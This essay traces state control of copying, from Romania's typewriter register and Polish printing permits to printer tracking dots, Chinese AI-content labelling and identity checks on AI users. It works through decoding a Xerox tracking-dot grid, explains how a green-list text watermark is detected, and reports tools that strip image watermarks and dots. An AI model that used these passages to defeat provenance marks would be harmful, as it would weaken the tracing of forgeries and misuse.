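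The magazine also tells of Ilona Bartha, an 84-year-old widow in Cluj. She reportedly went to the police about her late husband's typewriter, which was in the attic and too heavy for her to carry, and offered it to them. A week later they took it and arrested her for owning an unregistered machine, and a court sentenced her to three months in prison. The story is weak evidence, because the magazine was campaigning against the regime and gives no source. If true, it resembles the English prosecutions over faulty imprints, in which people who came forward or worked openly were the easiest to punish.

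The Canadian board dates the "typewriter decree" to October 1985, but the decree was already news in 1983. The contents list of the *Situation Report* of 18 April 1983, a bulletin from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe, includes new restrictions on typewriters and copying machines. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, an essay from the same year, reports that the decree took effect on 28 April. The board's main reference is a January 1986 article in the magazine *Index on Censorship*. The board's researchers probably mistook a date connected with that article for the decree's. The government may also have tightened enforcement in late 1985, but the police permits that the board describes were already part of the 1983 system.

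### How examiners match a page to a machine

An examiner starts with features that a typewriter shares with others of its model. The shapes of the letters narrow the search to certain manufacturers and years, and so does the spacing, because each model moves the paper a fixed distance after every letter. If the letters on a page are 2.54 millimetres apart, a machine that spaces them at 2.3 millimetres cannot have typed the page.

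The shapes of letters alone can expose a forgery. In a newsletter from the type foundry LettError, a designer recalls examining scans of supposed KGB correspondence from 1982 to 1990. He recognised the lettering as Trixie, an imitation typewriter face that he had drawn in 1991. The documents therefore could not be genuine, though he could not tell from the typeface who had made them.

An examiner identifies a particular machine by its faults. Metal letters chip and wear down. A bent type bar, the arm that carries a letter to the paper, may print an "r" slightly too low or tilt it to the left. One side of a letter may strike harder than the other. The examiner checks whether the same faults recur throughout the page and in the police sample. A single faint "e" might come from a wrinkle in the paper, but if forty have the same broken edge, the type itself is probably damaged.

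Combining several faults makes a coincidence less likely. Suppose that one typewriter in ten has the right letter shapes and spacing, one in twenty has a similarly worn "e", and one in fifty prints its "r" too low. If these features are independent, one machine in 10,000 (10 × 20 × 50) will have all three. But heavily used machines of the same model tend to develop similar faults, so the features may not be independent, and the real chance of a coincidence could be higher.

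Faults also change as a machine ages, which is why the Romanian police wanted a new sample every year. An owner could change them deliberately by filing a letter or having the type replaced. Carbon copies are harder to examine than the top sheet because the carbon blurs small defects.

Police without a register can still compare an anonymous page with old letters from a suspect's home. Examiners used this method in the case of Alger Hiss, a former American official convicted of perjury in 1950 after denying that he had passed on secret documents. They compared copies of the documents with letters that his household had typed years earlier. The defence found a Woodstock typewriter, number N230099, but Time's essay noted decades later that nobody had established what part, if any, it had played. A match between two pages does not prove which machine produced them or who typed them.

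### Searching half a million samples

Investigators are most tempted to search a register when they have a leaflet but no suspect. They could compare the leaflet with every typing sample on file, but even an accurate method would produce many false matches. With 500,000 samples and one false match per 10,000 comparisons, about 50 other typewriters would match in addition to the one used for the leaflet. Each of these 51 machines would have about a 2% chance of being the right one. If the owner had never registered the typewriter used, all the matches would be false.

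A second clue, such as a postmark, would narrow the search. Voyame notes that Romania had 40 departments besides Bucharest. If the postmark limited the search to one department with a fortieth of the samples, the police would have 12,500 to compare and could expect about one false match, so they would question two households instead of 51. A register of typewriters was therefore much more useful to a police force that already opened people's letters and paid their neighbours to inform on them. Makers of colour copiers later avoided the need for this kind of search by having each machine print its serial number on the page.

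The East German security service, the Stasi, also kept a library of typewriter "fingerprints" to trace unapproved texts, according to *Disadvantages of Typewriters*, an article on a personal website. The best-known East German search through samples concerned handwriting. In 1981 police in the Halle area found the body of a murdered boy in a suitcase, along with newspapers containing filled-in crosswords. With the Stasi's help, they compared more than 550,000 handwriting samples and eventually found the writer, a woman from Halle. The murderer was her daughter's boyfriend, who had used her flat. Detectives reached him by asking who else had been there.

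After correctly matching a text to a typewriter, police still needed ordinary detective work to make an arrest. The match led them to a household or an office, where several people might have used the machine, so they also needed a witness, a confession, or other evidence such as a draft of the text.

### The typewriter in the garden

Ion Bugan, a Romanian opponent of Ceaușescu, typed anti-communist leaflets on an unregistered typewriter. His daughter, the writer Carmen Bugan, remembers him burying it in his garden in The World's *How one writer retraced her roots through Romania's secret police records* (2014). She told the newspaper Dawn that it was "now or never" for him when he drove to Bucharest in March 1983, while his wife was in hospital, and protested in public. The police arrested him.

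The new decree took effect only on 28 April, so it cannot have applied to him. Any duty to register his typewriter came from the older rules that began in 1950. But the state could imprison him without a typewriter offence, because Article 166 of the criminal code punished "propaganda against the socialist state" with five to fifteen years in prison, however it was produced. Amnesty International's 1987 report on Romania mentions dozens of known prisoners of conscience and calls them only a fraction of the total, which censorship and fear made impossible to discover.

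Reviews of Carmen Bugan's memoir, *Burying the Typewriter*, differ on whether the family also owned a registered machine. The World mentions only one, which it calls the household typewriter, and leaves the question open. A registered machine would have given the family an innocent explanation for the sound of typing and satisfied an inspector, while leaflets typed on the unregistered one would have matched nothing in the police files.

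Burying the typewriter seems to have protected Bugan while he stayed anonymous, but once he protested in person, the police could identify him without a type sample. They later found the typewriter, hid microphones in the family's home and forced villagers and friends to inform on the family. They interrogated Carmen about her father when she was twelve. She eventually obtained more than 4,500 pages of documents, which suggests how much work the police put into watching a family they had already identified.

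The typewriter register could not stop protesters who wrote on walls or were prepared to sign their names. In 1981 a teenager in the northern town of Botoșani, who listened to Radio Free Europe, wrote anti-communist slogans on walls and fences. According to *Mugur Călinescu (1965-1985)*, he continued for a few months before the Securitate, the Romanian secret police, caught him. The Canadian board describes open letters as a common form of protest. In March 1989 six former senior Communist Party officials sent one to Ceaușescu. They had signed it, so nobody had to trace it, and the government apparently put them under house arrest.

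### Locked copiers and carbon paper

A government that owns nearly all the copying equipment can control it with locks and guards. Romania planned to guard its state printing works, according to the title of a Radio Free Europe report, *Romanian Socialist Printing Organizations to be under Guard* (Dumitrescu, 1961). In the Soviet Union, institutions kept photocopiers in locked rooms and recorded who used them. Employees needed a superior's permission to make a copy. The machines were expensive and few, which made the rule fairly easy to enforce, although some people with access copied forbidden books after hours. The Soviet Interior Ministry gave up police control of photocopiers around 1989, when the press was already printing much that had been forbidden.

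There is little evidence that the Soviet Union had a general rule like Romania's for typewriters, although popular accounts often claim that every one had to be registered with the KGB. Shops sold portable typewriters to private buyers. The claim probably grew out of narrower practices. Many offices locked up their typewriters over public holidays and gave type samples to security officers, and the KGB confiscated machines when it searched dissidents' flats.

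Typewriters were the main tool of Soviet *samizdat*, or self-publishing, in which readers copied banned texts and passed them on. To make several copies at once, a typist put carbon paper between thin sheets and struck the keys hard. The dissident singer Alexander Galich sang in the 1960s that an Erika typewriter takes four copies, and that this is enough. Erika was a nationalised East German company that supplied typewriters with Cyrillic letters to the rest of the Soviet bloc.

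Four copies were enough because readers could retype them. Suppose each typing yields six copies and two of the six readers retype the text. The number of typings then doubles each round, so five rounds produce 31 typings and 186 copies. If only one reader in each batch retypes it, five rounds produce five typings and 30 copies.

| Round | Typings if two readers retype | Total copies if two readers retype | Total copies if one reader retypes |
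|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 42 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 90 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 186 | 30 |

Retyping also removed the mark that police could match to a type sample. Each typist used a different machine, so the police could at best trace a copy from the fifth round to one of the last sixteen typists. To find the author, they had to work backwards from reader to reader, and one person who refused to talk could stop them. Retyping made the text less accurate, since a later typist would usually copy earlier mistakes and add new ones.

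Copying by typewriter was also slow. Typing a 200-page book at eight pages an hour takes about 25 hours, so the 31 typings would take 775 hours, or more than four hours for each copy. Once somebody had typed the stencils, a duplicator could print the same 186 copies in a day or two, so communist governments had good reason to worry more about duplicators than about typewriters.

### Permits and order books

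East Germany required a state permit for most printing and duplicating. The Protestant churches could duplicate material for their own use without one, and in the 1980s opposition groups used this exception by printing in church rooms and marking their newsletters "for internal church use only". In November 1987 the Stasi raided the Environmental Library, a group that met in a parish building of the Zion Church in East Berlin. Officers seized duplicating machines and arrested several people. Supporters held vigils, Western reporters covered them, and the government soon released the prisoners. The exception gave the groups a place to print and some church protection, but it also made their machines easier for the Stasi to find.

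Poland made a similar exception in August 1984, when it reorganised its controls and did not list typewriters among the equipment covered. The government had banned the independent trade union Solidarity two years earlier, and underground printers were publishing in large quantities. The new regulation, printed in the official journal Dziennik Ustaw (1984), covered equipment from typesetting machines and presses to photocopiers and hand-operated screen-printing kits.

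Anybody who wanted to run a printing business needed a permit from the Minister of Culture and Art. The applicant had to explain why the business was needed and get a ministry or another official body to confirm the need. He also had to supply the machines' serial numbers, a plan of where they would stand in the room, and opinions from the labour inspector and the fire brigade. The ministry sent a copy of each permit to the censorship office. The permit holder needed further consent to replace a machine.

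The minister could refuse an application if the business would break the press law or if the applicant could not show how he would obtain supplies. Because the state allocated paper and ink, officials could use the second ground to turn down a printer without mentioning politics.

Churches, trade unions and other organisations could use duplicators, photocopiers and screen-printing kits for their own needs without a permit, but they had to register them within fourteen days of getting them. Private owners had to register such machines too. Applicants had to state why they needed the machine, where it came from and who would keep it secure. The authority could cancel the registration if somebody used the machine to break the press law. An owner without a registration document was not allowed to operate the machine or buy printing supplies for it. Under the definitions used for cars and presses,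 these rules were closer to licensing than to registration.

The regulation also required printers to record each customer's name and address in an order book, along with the title, the print run and the date the authorities approved the text. They had to keep the book for ten years and the supporting documents for two, whereas the English law of 1799 required a printer to keep a marked copy for only six months. The Polish rules applied even to makers of rubber stamps, who had to keep an impression of every stamp and the name of the person authorised to collect it, presumably because a stamp could make a forged paper look official.

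These rules did not affect printers who stayed out of the system. The registration forms required the manufacturer, a serial number and proof of where the owner had obtained the machine. Underground printers used homemade screen-printing frames of wood and fabric, which had no manufacturer or serial number, and duplicators smuggled in from Sweden or France, which they could not register without admitting to the smuggling. They also mixed their own ink and paid workers in state printing houses to run off jobs at night. Even if the printing house had a permit, these jobs never appeared in its order book.

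Bibliographers have listed several thousand underground books and pamphlets from Poland between 1976 and 1989, as well as thousands of periodicals. These lists omit publications that have no surviving copies. The Warsaw weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze* began in 1982 and appeared almost 300 times before it closed in 1989, with print runs in the tens of thousands. Typists with carbon paper could not have produced that many copies. At six copies per typing, a single issue of 50,000 would have required more than 8,000 typings, and the news would have been weeks old by the time the last copies were ready. The weekly was still appearing nearly five years after the regulation came into force.

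### Why control held better in Romania

The typewriter decree is the most obvious difference between the two countries, but they differed in many other ways. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) says Romania had less samizdat than other communist countries because it had the most repressive political police and because it made people register their typewriters. It does not separate the two effects.

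Its main witness, Borbély Ernő, talks mostly about the police. He was a philosophy teacher who founded a group to defend the rights of Romania's Hungarians. Many of the group's texts came from Hungary, Austria and France. He limited its core to three people because he expected the Securitate to listen in on them and knew it had collaborators all over the country. The group wanted to send its own texts to Western radio stations, which would broadcast them back to Romania. A broadcast could reach far more people than a typist could, and it left no copies for the police to examine.

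Informers could reduce copying even where they never caught a typist. Each reader had to decide whether the person who had lent him the text was reliable, and whether the next person would be. In the retyping example, if fear stops half of the willing readers from retyping the text, five rounds yield 30 copies instead of 186. If it stops three quarters of them, five rounds yield about twelve. A text that depends on trust can therefore stop circulating even if nobody ever compares a type sample. A register adds to the fear, because people who type leaflets on a machine known to the police must worry that the page could be traced to them, as well as that a friend could inform on them.

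Besides informers, the Securitate relied on personal letters, which a Radio Romania International programme describes as one of its preferred sources. The law also made it harder to get help from abroad, since Decree 408 required Romanians to report any contact with a foreigner to the police within 24 hours. This would have been a serious obstacle to smuggling in a duplicator or even stencils, both of which Polish printers received from exiles and Western supporters.

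In Poland, the underground press could draw on a much larger part of the population. Solidarity had claimed around ten million members in 1981, and many of them went on buying, hiding and distributing its publications after the ban. The Catholic Church offered meeting places and some protection. If the police arrested a printer and took his duplicator, another group could often replace both. Smuggled equipment was useful because people were willing to operate it and readers were willing to pay for the paper. In Romania, anyone using a smuggled duplicator would also have had to find a place where no neighbour would report the noise.

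An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that Hungary's formal controls resembled those of its neighbours but that its officials used them differently. Officials still forbade attacks on the Soviet presence or on the Communist Party's right to rule, but they made surprising exceptions even to these rules. Borbély likewise remembered that dissidents in Hungary were watched but had more freedom than he did, and that more banned texts circulated there.

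The Soviet Union had a formidable political police but no general typewriter register, and typed samizdat spread there for decades. This suggests that the Romanian decree may have had some effect of its own, perhaps by frightening people who might otherwise have typed a few pages. But the Soviet Union was also far larger, with big cities full of educated readers and foreign correspondents who could publicise arrests, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference between the two countries came from the register.

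The register did not end leafleting in Romania either. In late January 1989, almost six years after the decree, the police arrested three journalists and accused them of producing pamphlets against Ceaușescu. They were still in detention in mid-July, and nobody outside knew where. Ceaușescu fell that December, and the new government repealed the typewriter decree within days.

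## Hidden marks that tie a copy to a machine

Romanian police had to collect type samples because a typewriter does not print its own serial number. Most colour copiers and colour laser printers print theirs in a pattern of yellow dots too small to notice. Manufacturers added the dots to help central banks catch counterfeiters, and the public learned of them only in 2004. China has openly required copy shops to record their customers and, since September 2025, AI companies to mark the text, pictures and sound that their models generate.

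### Why manufacturers added the dots

Without a code on the page, investigators could often identify a copier's model but not the individual machine. In 1971 activists stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers. As Anzuoni recounts in *Tracing Paper*, Xerox helped the FBI trace the copies to its model 660 and gave it a list of customers who leased one. The company's leaders then decided to stop cooperating. The FBI put more than 200 agents on the case but never prosecuted anyone for the burglary.

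Anzuoni dates the first dots to the mid-1980s, when the Japanese-American company Fuji-Xerox developed them and Japan became the first government to require traceable codes. By the early 1990s, central banks in Europe feared that cheap colour copying would let ordinary people forge banknotes, and manufacturers feared that governments would restrict their products. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history drawn from official documents, describes a bargain in which the manufacturers, through their trade association in Japan, offered a "voluntary arrangement" to mark every page. The arrangement seems to have begun in 1993. No American law required the dots, but Anzuoni cites industry insiders who said officials had made it clear that unmarked machines might be hard to sell in the United States.

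To trace a forged banknote, an investigator scanned it into an ordinary computer and ran a program called Bitmap, which identified the copier's manufacturer. He then asked a designated employee of that company which machine had printed the note. Manufacturers provided this service free. By 1998 some 23 countries were receiving the software. A letter from the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) mentions upgrades every two or three years to cover new copiers.

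The serial number identifies a buyer only if someone recorded the sale. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, dealers typically store the purchaser's details in a database with the serial number. Police take the number to the dealer, or to the manufacturer if it has access to the same records. Service contracts can also show where a machine is. A private resale for cash could leave no record of the new owner, a gap that Romania's typewriter decree had tried to close.

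The dots became publicly known in October 2004, when the Dutch news site Webwereld reported that railway police were using them to investigate a suspected gang of ticket forgers. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004) quotes a national police spokesman, who confirmed that the police had successfully traced printers this way before.

### Reading a page from a copy shop

The EFF asked its supporters to send in test pages to help it work out the code. Its researchers also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that the right-hand part of the pattern, which encoded the serial number, stayed the same, while the parts that encoded the date and time changed slightly with each printing. In October 2005 the EFF announced in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* that it had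 broken the code of one product line, the Xerox DocuColor.

A DocuColor machine prints a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. Each of the lower seven rows has a value, from 64 down to 1, and a reader adds up the values of the dots in a column to get a number. The top row and the left-hand column hold check dots, which the machine adds where needed to make the number of dots in a row or column odd. If a reader misses one dot, its row and column will both have an even number, and the missed dot is where they cross.

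One of the EFF's test pages came from a DocuColor 12 in a FedEx Kinko's copy shop at 201 Sacramento Street, San Francisco. The table shows the four columns that contain the printer's serial number. The EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains that the columns are read from right to left, so column 14 comes first.

| Row | Column 14 | Column 13 | Column 12 | Column 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
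| Check | | ● | | ● |
| 64 | | | | |
| 32 | | | | ● |
| 16 | ● | | ● | ● |
| 8 | | | ● | ● |
| 4 | ● | ● | ● | |
| 2 | | | | |
| 1 | ● | ● | | ● |
| **Total** | **21** | **05** | **28** | **57** |

In column 14 of the grid, for example, 16 + 4 + 1 makes 21, the first two digits of the serial number 21052857. Five other columns contain 05, 06, 21, 12 and 50, which give the time of printing as 12:50 on 21 June 2005.

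Each grid measures half an inch by one inch, and the machine repeats it over the whole printed side. A letter-sized sheet has room for well over a hundred grids, so a torn scrap may be enough to read the code. Blue light makes the yellow dots look black, and the pattern is then visible through a magnifying glass.

The dots can be useful even to someone without access to sales records. Seth Schoen of the EFF told Tom's Hardware that he could determine whether two pages came from the same printer and which page was printed first. In January 2025, collectors examined Pokémon cards that sellers had presented as prototypes from 1996 and found dots dating many of them to 2024. Unless the printer's clock was wrong by decades, the dots showed that those cards were fakes, but they did not identify the forger.

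### How common the dots are

The largest published survey, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018), comes from the Technical University of Dresden. Richter, Escher and colleagues analysed 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found four dot patterns, with grids of 48, 64, 69 or 98 points. Only one of the patterns was new, although The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) describes all four that way. According to Moody's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots, Develop Free Software To Defeat It* (2018), the researchers could always extract the manufacturer and serial number, and for some printers also the date and time.

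Help Net Security's *Researchers release app that masks printers’ tracking dots* reports dots on pages from "most" of the printers sampled but gives no percentage. The Register says machines by Brother, Samsung and Tektronix seemed to have none. Those companies' current printers may differ, because the sample included old machines. Some of the pages came from a German institute that had studied the dots in 2005, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). A printer without yellow dots may still use another mark. In 2017 the EFF stopped updating its list of printers and warned that all recent colour laser models probably had some kind of tracking code.

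The Dresden team also published free software to defeat the four patterns. It erases the dots from the blank areas of a scan, or prints extra dots on a paper copy so that nobody can tell which ones belong to the code. Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, found that the software detected nothing on a page from a Xerox DocuColor, although the dots were visible under ultraviolet light. Someone who relied on the software would have wrongly thought the page was anonymous.

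When the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein (ULD) bought a new office copier, it asked about hidden codes, but neither the dealer nor the manufacturer gave a clear answer. Its staff examined the copier's output with a pocket microscope and found dots on every colour page but none on black pages. ULD's *Vorsicht* (2019) concludes that a machine that secretly marks pages and offers no way to turn the marking off falls short of European data protection law. The authority kept the copier and advised its employees to print in black and white when in doubt.

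The secrecy also meant that no legislature had debated what else the police could use the dots for. Xerox told the EFF that it identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency, but no American law required the company or the US Secret Service to keep to that limit. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that by 2007 Europol, the European Union's police agency, was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. The dots were therefore being used for more than the purpose that central banks gave for them. Many of these documents may themselves have been forgeries, such as tickets or identity papers, so the figure is not evidence that the police were tracing pamphleteers.

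### What identified Reality Winner

The best-known case involving the dots may not have depended on them. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. Journalists there sent the NSA a scan on 30 May and asked whether the report was genuine. The Justice Department announced Winner's arrest on 5 June, a few hours after the site published its story.

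The published scan still had its yellow dots. Robert Graham, a security researcher, decoded them within hours and found a printer's serial number and a time, 6:20 on 9 May 2017. This could have led the NSA to one printer, but the agency would still have needed to know who had used it at that time to find the person.

It already had that information. According to the FBI's affidavit, the scan showed creases, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out of the building. The NSA's own records showed that six people had printed it. The agency checked their work computers and found email contact with The Intercept only on Winner's. She admitted the leak when FBI agents questioned her.

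Anzuoni notes that neither the Justice Department nor the FBI mentioned the dots when announcing the arrest, although security experts thought they had helped. The public evidence does not support the claim that the dots exposed her, though *Geheime Daten auf dem Druckpapier* (2018), a press release from the Dresden researchers' university, states it as fact. The NSA may have used the dots to confirm what its records showed, but the records were enough to reduce the suspects from six to one. Even if The Intercept had removed the dots and creases by retyping the report, as readers of samizdat did, the NSA would still have known who printed it.

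### China's copy shops

The dots on the test page from San Francisco lead to a copy shop where anybody could walk in and pay cash, so they don't identify the customer. An investigator who arrived weeks later would have to hope that a camera or a card payment had recorded who it was.

China requires print shops to record who orders copies. In May 2010, two years after large protests in Tibet, newspapers reported that the authorities in Lhasa, the regional capital, were requiring print and photocopy shops to obtain a new permit and to write down each customer's name and address, the document's title and the number of copies. China's national printing regulations treat commercial photocopying as printing and require businesses to check and register the jobs they accept. Rules issued in 2003 require printers to note the identity card number of the person who places an order and to keep the supporting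 papers for two years.

Unlike the English law of 1799, the Lhasa rule covered anyone who needed a photocopy, not only people who ordered a printing job. The Chinese record also includes the document's title, which yellow dots do not. Police can search the record for suspicious titles before anyone complains about a leaflet, but they can use the dots only after someone has found the page.

Customers in Lhasa could see the clerk writing down their names and decide not to make the copy. That openness makes the rule easier to evade and probably more intimidating. Buyers of colour printers did not know about the dots before 2004, so they had no reason to change their behaviour and could not object to them.

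### Marking what an AI model produces

An AI company can mark its output in the file or in the content itself. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, and it has room for a company's name, a date and a long reference number. But a screenshot does not copy it, and many websites delete it when they compress an upload. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. It is copied along with the content but can hold much less information.

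One way to watermark text is to use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division after every word. The model slightly favours green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be green. If 140 are green, the text almost certainly came from the model, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in ten million texts.

If the user then rewrites the second half, the untouched half still has about 70 green words and the new half about 50, or 120 in total. Chance produces at least that many roughly three times in a thousand, so the count is still reasonable evidence that a model wrote some of the text.

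A watermarked text that has been half rewritten would be poor evidence of who had asked for it. To identify users, the company could give each account its own key and test a suspicious text against all of them. With a million accounts, the original text would probably match only the right one, but the half-rewritten text would also match about 3,000 others by chance. Police would have the same problem comparing one leaflet with half a million type samples. Companies can use longer texts or more efficient codes, and an image has room for a stronger signal. A 32-bit code, if it survives intact, can distinguish more than four billion accounts. But identifying one account among millions always takes more information than detecting whether content is artificial, so editing is likely to destroy a user's identifier before the evidence that AI made the content.

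China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, mainly concern whether something is artificial. AI services must add a visible or audible notice, such as a line of text or a sign on a picture, to content that could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, giving the company's name or code and a reference number for the item. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find it. If the label is missing but they detect other signs of AI, they must flag the file as suspected AI content. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

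The label does not contain the user's name, but a company that keeps the reference number with its account records can use it to find the user, much as a dealer looks up a printer's serial number. One clause lets a company supply content without the visible notice if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep a log that includes the recipient's details for at least six months.

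Ordinary handling often removes a metadata label. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a standard metadata label to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. Watermarks last longer. Google designed its SynthID image watermark to survive cropping, resizing and compression, but it warns that the text version becomes much harder to detect after a thorough rewrite or a translation. Deliberate attacks are more effective than ordinary handling at removing watermarks. Kassis and Hengartner, in *UnMarker* (2025), removed them from images without knowing how each scheme worked, and even the most resistant scheme then detected no more than 43% of its own images.

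A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person made something, especially since people can run open-weight models without any marking. A mark is better evidence, but someone may have forged it. The Dresden software lets users print their own dot patterns, and the check dots in the Xerox code catch only reading errors, so a careful forger could put another machine's serial number on a page. A digital signature makes metadata much harder to fake, but no harder to delete.

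Even a genuine mark identifies only a machine or an account. The German data protection authority found that its copier kept a log, which anyone at the machine could read under the standard settings. The log could link a printout to a particular computer and sometimes to a user account, but a colleague might have been using that computer. Families share AI accounts, thieves steal passwords, and a business's account may serve thousands of people. An AI company that checks a passport when somebody opens an account learns who opened it, but not who typed a request six months later.

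## Identity checks on the users of AI models

Most people can still open an account with OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude without showing a passport. OpenAI checks the identity of businesses that want certain models, adults whom its software has mistaken for teenagers, and security researchers who want fewer refusals. Anthropic says it mainly checks accounts it has flagged for possible breaches of its rules. China requires a much larger share of users to verify their identity. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models and then vetted the first organisations to receive a new OpenAI model.

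The table is based on the help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Check | What sets it off | What the user shows | What a pass brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organisations | A customer wants certain models or functions | Business records, an identity document or both | The model or function, unless it needs further approval |
| OpenAI, age | Software suspects a minor, or local law requires a check | A selfie, an identity document or both | The adult version of ChatGPT |
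| OpenAI, cybersecurity | An individual applies | An identity document and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals from some models |
| Anthropic | Anthropic flags an account, or a user wants certain capabilities | An identity document and sometimes a selfie | Continued use, or the capability |

### Passports for advanced models

OpenAI began identity checks on organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), businesses building on OpenAI's platform gained access to advanced models and extra functions if they passed. The customer follows a prompt in the account, photographs a passport, driving licence or similar document and, if asked, takes a selfie. OpenAI accepts only physical originals, so it rejects scans and the digital driving licences that some governments issue. It also rejects student cards.

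OpenAI's check has become stricter. An identity document could originally verify one organisation every 90 days. Each person may now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. It may also ask a business for its legal name, address, tax number and intended use of the models, and compare the answers with official records. These questions move the check towards vetting how the models are used as well as who uses them.

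Staff cannot overrule a failed check, and a customer can retry or appeal only if OpenAI's notice includes that option. Some early failures were probably software faults. In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization could not be verified*, a customer reported that a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card had all failed, with a message that the link had expired. Another customer warned people not to email their documents to OpenAI's support staff, because an outside company, Persona, ran the checks.

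OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for a government document too. It makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

### Guessing a user's age

In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists evidence its software uses, including the age of the account, the hours when the user is active and the age the user gave. The software may also use the general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the software estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI keeps the account open but moves it to a version for teenagers, which limits graphic violence, sexual role play and some other material. OpenAI also invites the user to prove their age.

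To confirm their age to OpenAI, an adult takes a live selfie or photographs an identity document, depending on the country. They may cover the document's number. The company Persona checks the images and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images, and it stops estimating the person's age itself.

This method spares most adults from showing a document, but it requires analysing people's habits with software even when they have done nothing to prompt a check. Even fairly accurate software can misclassify many adults. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are under 18, and that the software correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would move 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults to the teenage version, so a third of the people moved would be adults. These rates are invented, because neither OpenAI page gives an error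 rate. OpenAI has chosen to err in this direction by applying the teenage version when it is unsure of a user's age.

In January OpenAI promised that adults wrongly classified as teenagers would always have a fast, simple way to correct the mistake. By November some accounts could not use the age check, and a fault in the phone apps was offering it to people who could not use it. If a new age estimate moved adults to the teenage version, they could still verify their age at any time.

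### Where the law requires a check

The age check is compulsory for ChatGPT users in Italy, where the data protection authority temporarily blocked the service in 2023, partly because OpenAI did not check ages. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that people who miss the deadline can lose their accounts. They can recover an account with a check through the payments company Stripe, but this does not change the age OpenAI has on file. An adult who recovers an account this way may therefore still have the teenage version and need to prove their age again to Persona.

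China's real-name rule covers adults as well as minors. The country's regulations on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, apply to software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' identities using a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the national online identity service. They may not let unverified users publish anything through the service.

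In China, a phone number is usually enough to verify a user of an AI model, because telephone companies must check the identity of anybody who buys one. The user types in a code from a text message, and the AI company may never see an identity card. To find the user, the police ask the AI company for the number and the telephone company for the name, much as investigators take a colour copier's serial number to the dealer. This check resembles registration more than licensing, since nobody judges whether the user is suitable, but it excludes people who cannot get a number or another accepted proof of identity.

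In April 2023 the Chinese internet regulator repeated the real-name duty in its draft regulations on generative AI, but left it out of the final version, which took effect that August. The omission probably made little difference, because the deep synthesis rule and China's general cybersecurity law still applied. In December 2025 the regulator proposed that companies offering human-like AI companions should recognise probable minors, move them to a restricted mode and give them a way to appeal, much as OpenAI does.

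American legislators have concentrated on children. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify the age of every user, by more than a typed date of birth, and to keep minors away from AI companions. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age, so most of the people identifying themselves would be adults. California has passed a less strict law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system will ask for the user's age and then give apps only the age band. Users will not have to show a document, so they will be able to enter a false age.

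### Vetting security researchers

A request to find the weaknesses in a piece of software may be worded identically whether it comes from the software's owner or from someone planning to attack it. OpenAI's safeguards were therefore blocking legitimate security work, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). From February 2026, people who verified their identity could make such requests with fewer refusals, and in April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI defended identity checks as an objective test, because the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

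OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan and must set up a physical security key before the identity check. Persona runs the check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check covers a government document and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. OpenAI makes the final decision. Even an approved user may have to switch Daybreak on for a request, and some requests are still refused.

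A passport shows who opened an account but not who is using it months later. The security key reduces this weakness. It is a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy, so a thief who learns the password still cannot log in. Romania made it illegal for owners to lend their typewriters. OpenAI likewise forbids customers to share or resell Daybreak access, and it can partly enforce this rule through the key, although an owner could still lend the key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that a thief could also take over a session after the owner has logged in, unless every request needs the key.

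Keys also cost money, can be awkward for people with poor eyesight or limited dexterity, and are not on sale everywhere. Yubico (2026), which makes them, extended its special offer for OpenAI users to ten more countries on 1 September, the day the requirement began. OpenAI first told existing individual members to have a key by that date, but its later help page lists their deadline as 1 October.

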